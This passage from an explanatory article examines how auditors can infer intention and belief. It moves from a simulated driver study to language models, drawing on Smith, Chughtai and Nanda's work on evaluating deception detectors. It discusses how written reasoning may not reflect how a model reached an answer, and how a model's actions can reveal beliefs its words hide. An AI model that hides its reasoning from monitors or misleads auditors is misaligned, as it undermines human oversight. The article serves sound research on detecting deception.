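| Driver | Versions of the accident examined | Agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
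| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The method picked out the harmful driver and ruled out the cautious one, but its result for the reckless one was inconclusive. Cano Córdoba designed the three drivers to behave in these ways, so the example shows that the measures can recover a known difference. Testing whether they match people's judgements of intention would require a separate study.

The results also depend on which alternatives the auditor allows. Cano Córdoba excluded drivers that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because comparing a normal driver with one that never moves would be unfair. The method does not model beliefs either, so a car that misreads speed-limit signs of 30 as 80 would seem to be speeding on purpose, even if it was trying to obey every sign.

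### Auditing a language model

Misread signs are a simple case of a general difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps an observer infer the third. In the hotel suite test, for example, the auditor knows what the courier would lose, sees whether she buys the refund, and infers her credence.

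An auditor may know neither a language model's beliefs nor its desires. It is unclear whether the model cares about losing 400, or cares about anything the way a courier does. Smith and colleagues also find that a prompt can change what a model seems to believe, or lead it to play a role. If an auditor tells a model that an empty room would cost 400, the model might take the high price as a hint that something will go wrong. The auditor would then have changed the model's estimate of the odds when they meant to change only the cost.

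Reading the model's written reasoning may help an auditor. Smith and colleagues consider it useful evidence, partly because current models can do much less without it. But it doesn't always reflect the process that produced the answer, and later models may be able to do more without it. If a model writes that a step could fail and then adds a backup, the auditor has fairly good evidence that it took the risk into account. If it doesn't mention failure, the auditor learns much less, because the model may have left out something that affected its plan.

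A model's actions can be better evidence of its beliefs than its words. In an ordinary conversation, a model does little except produce text, so if it contradicts itself, the auditor may be unable to tell which statement reflects its belief. If the model can run commands, the auditor can also examine what it does. Suppose a coding agent has to convert a company's customer records to a new format. In one trial, the company has another copy of the records, and in the other it does not. If the agent makes a backup only in the second trial, it is probably responding to the harm that failure would cause, even if its written plan never mentions backups.

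The auditor would need to repeat the trials with different wording, because the agent might just have learned to make a backup whenever it reads "only copy". Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may want to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the second explanation becomes more likely. Similarly, if the agent makes a backup even when the records are worthless test data, it is probably following a habit.

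Some questions about belief may have no answer, even with good tests. Smith and colleagues describe someone who says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. The same may be true of an agent that books an ordinary room when the price is 80 and a refundable one when it is 400. The auditor can predict when the agent will prepare for failure, but there may be no further fact about whether, at the lower price, it believed that it would arrive.
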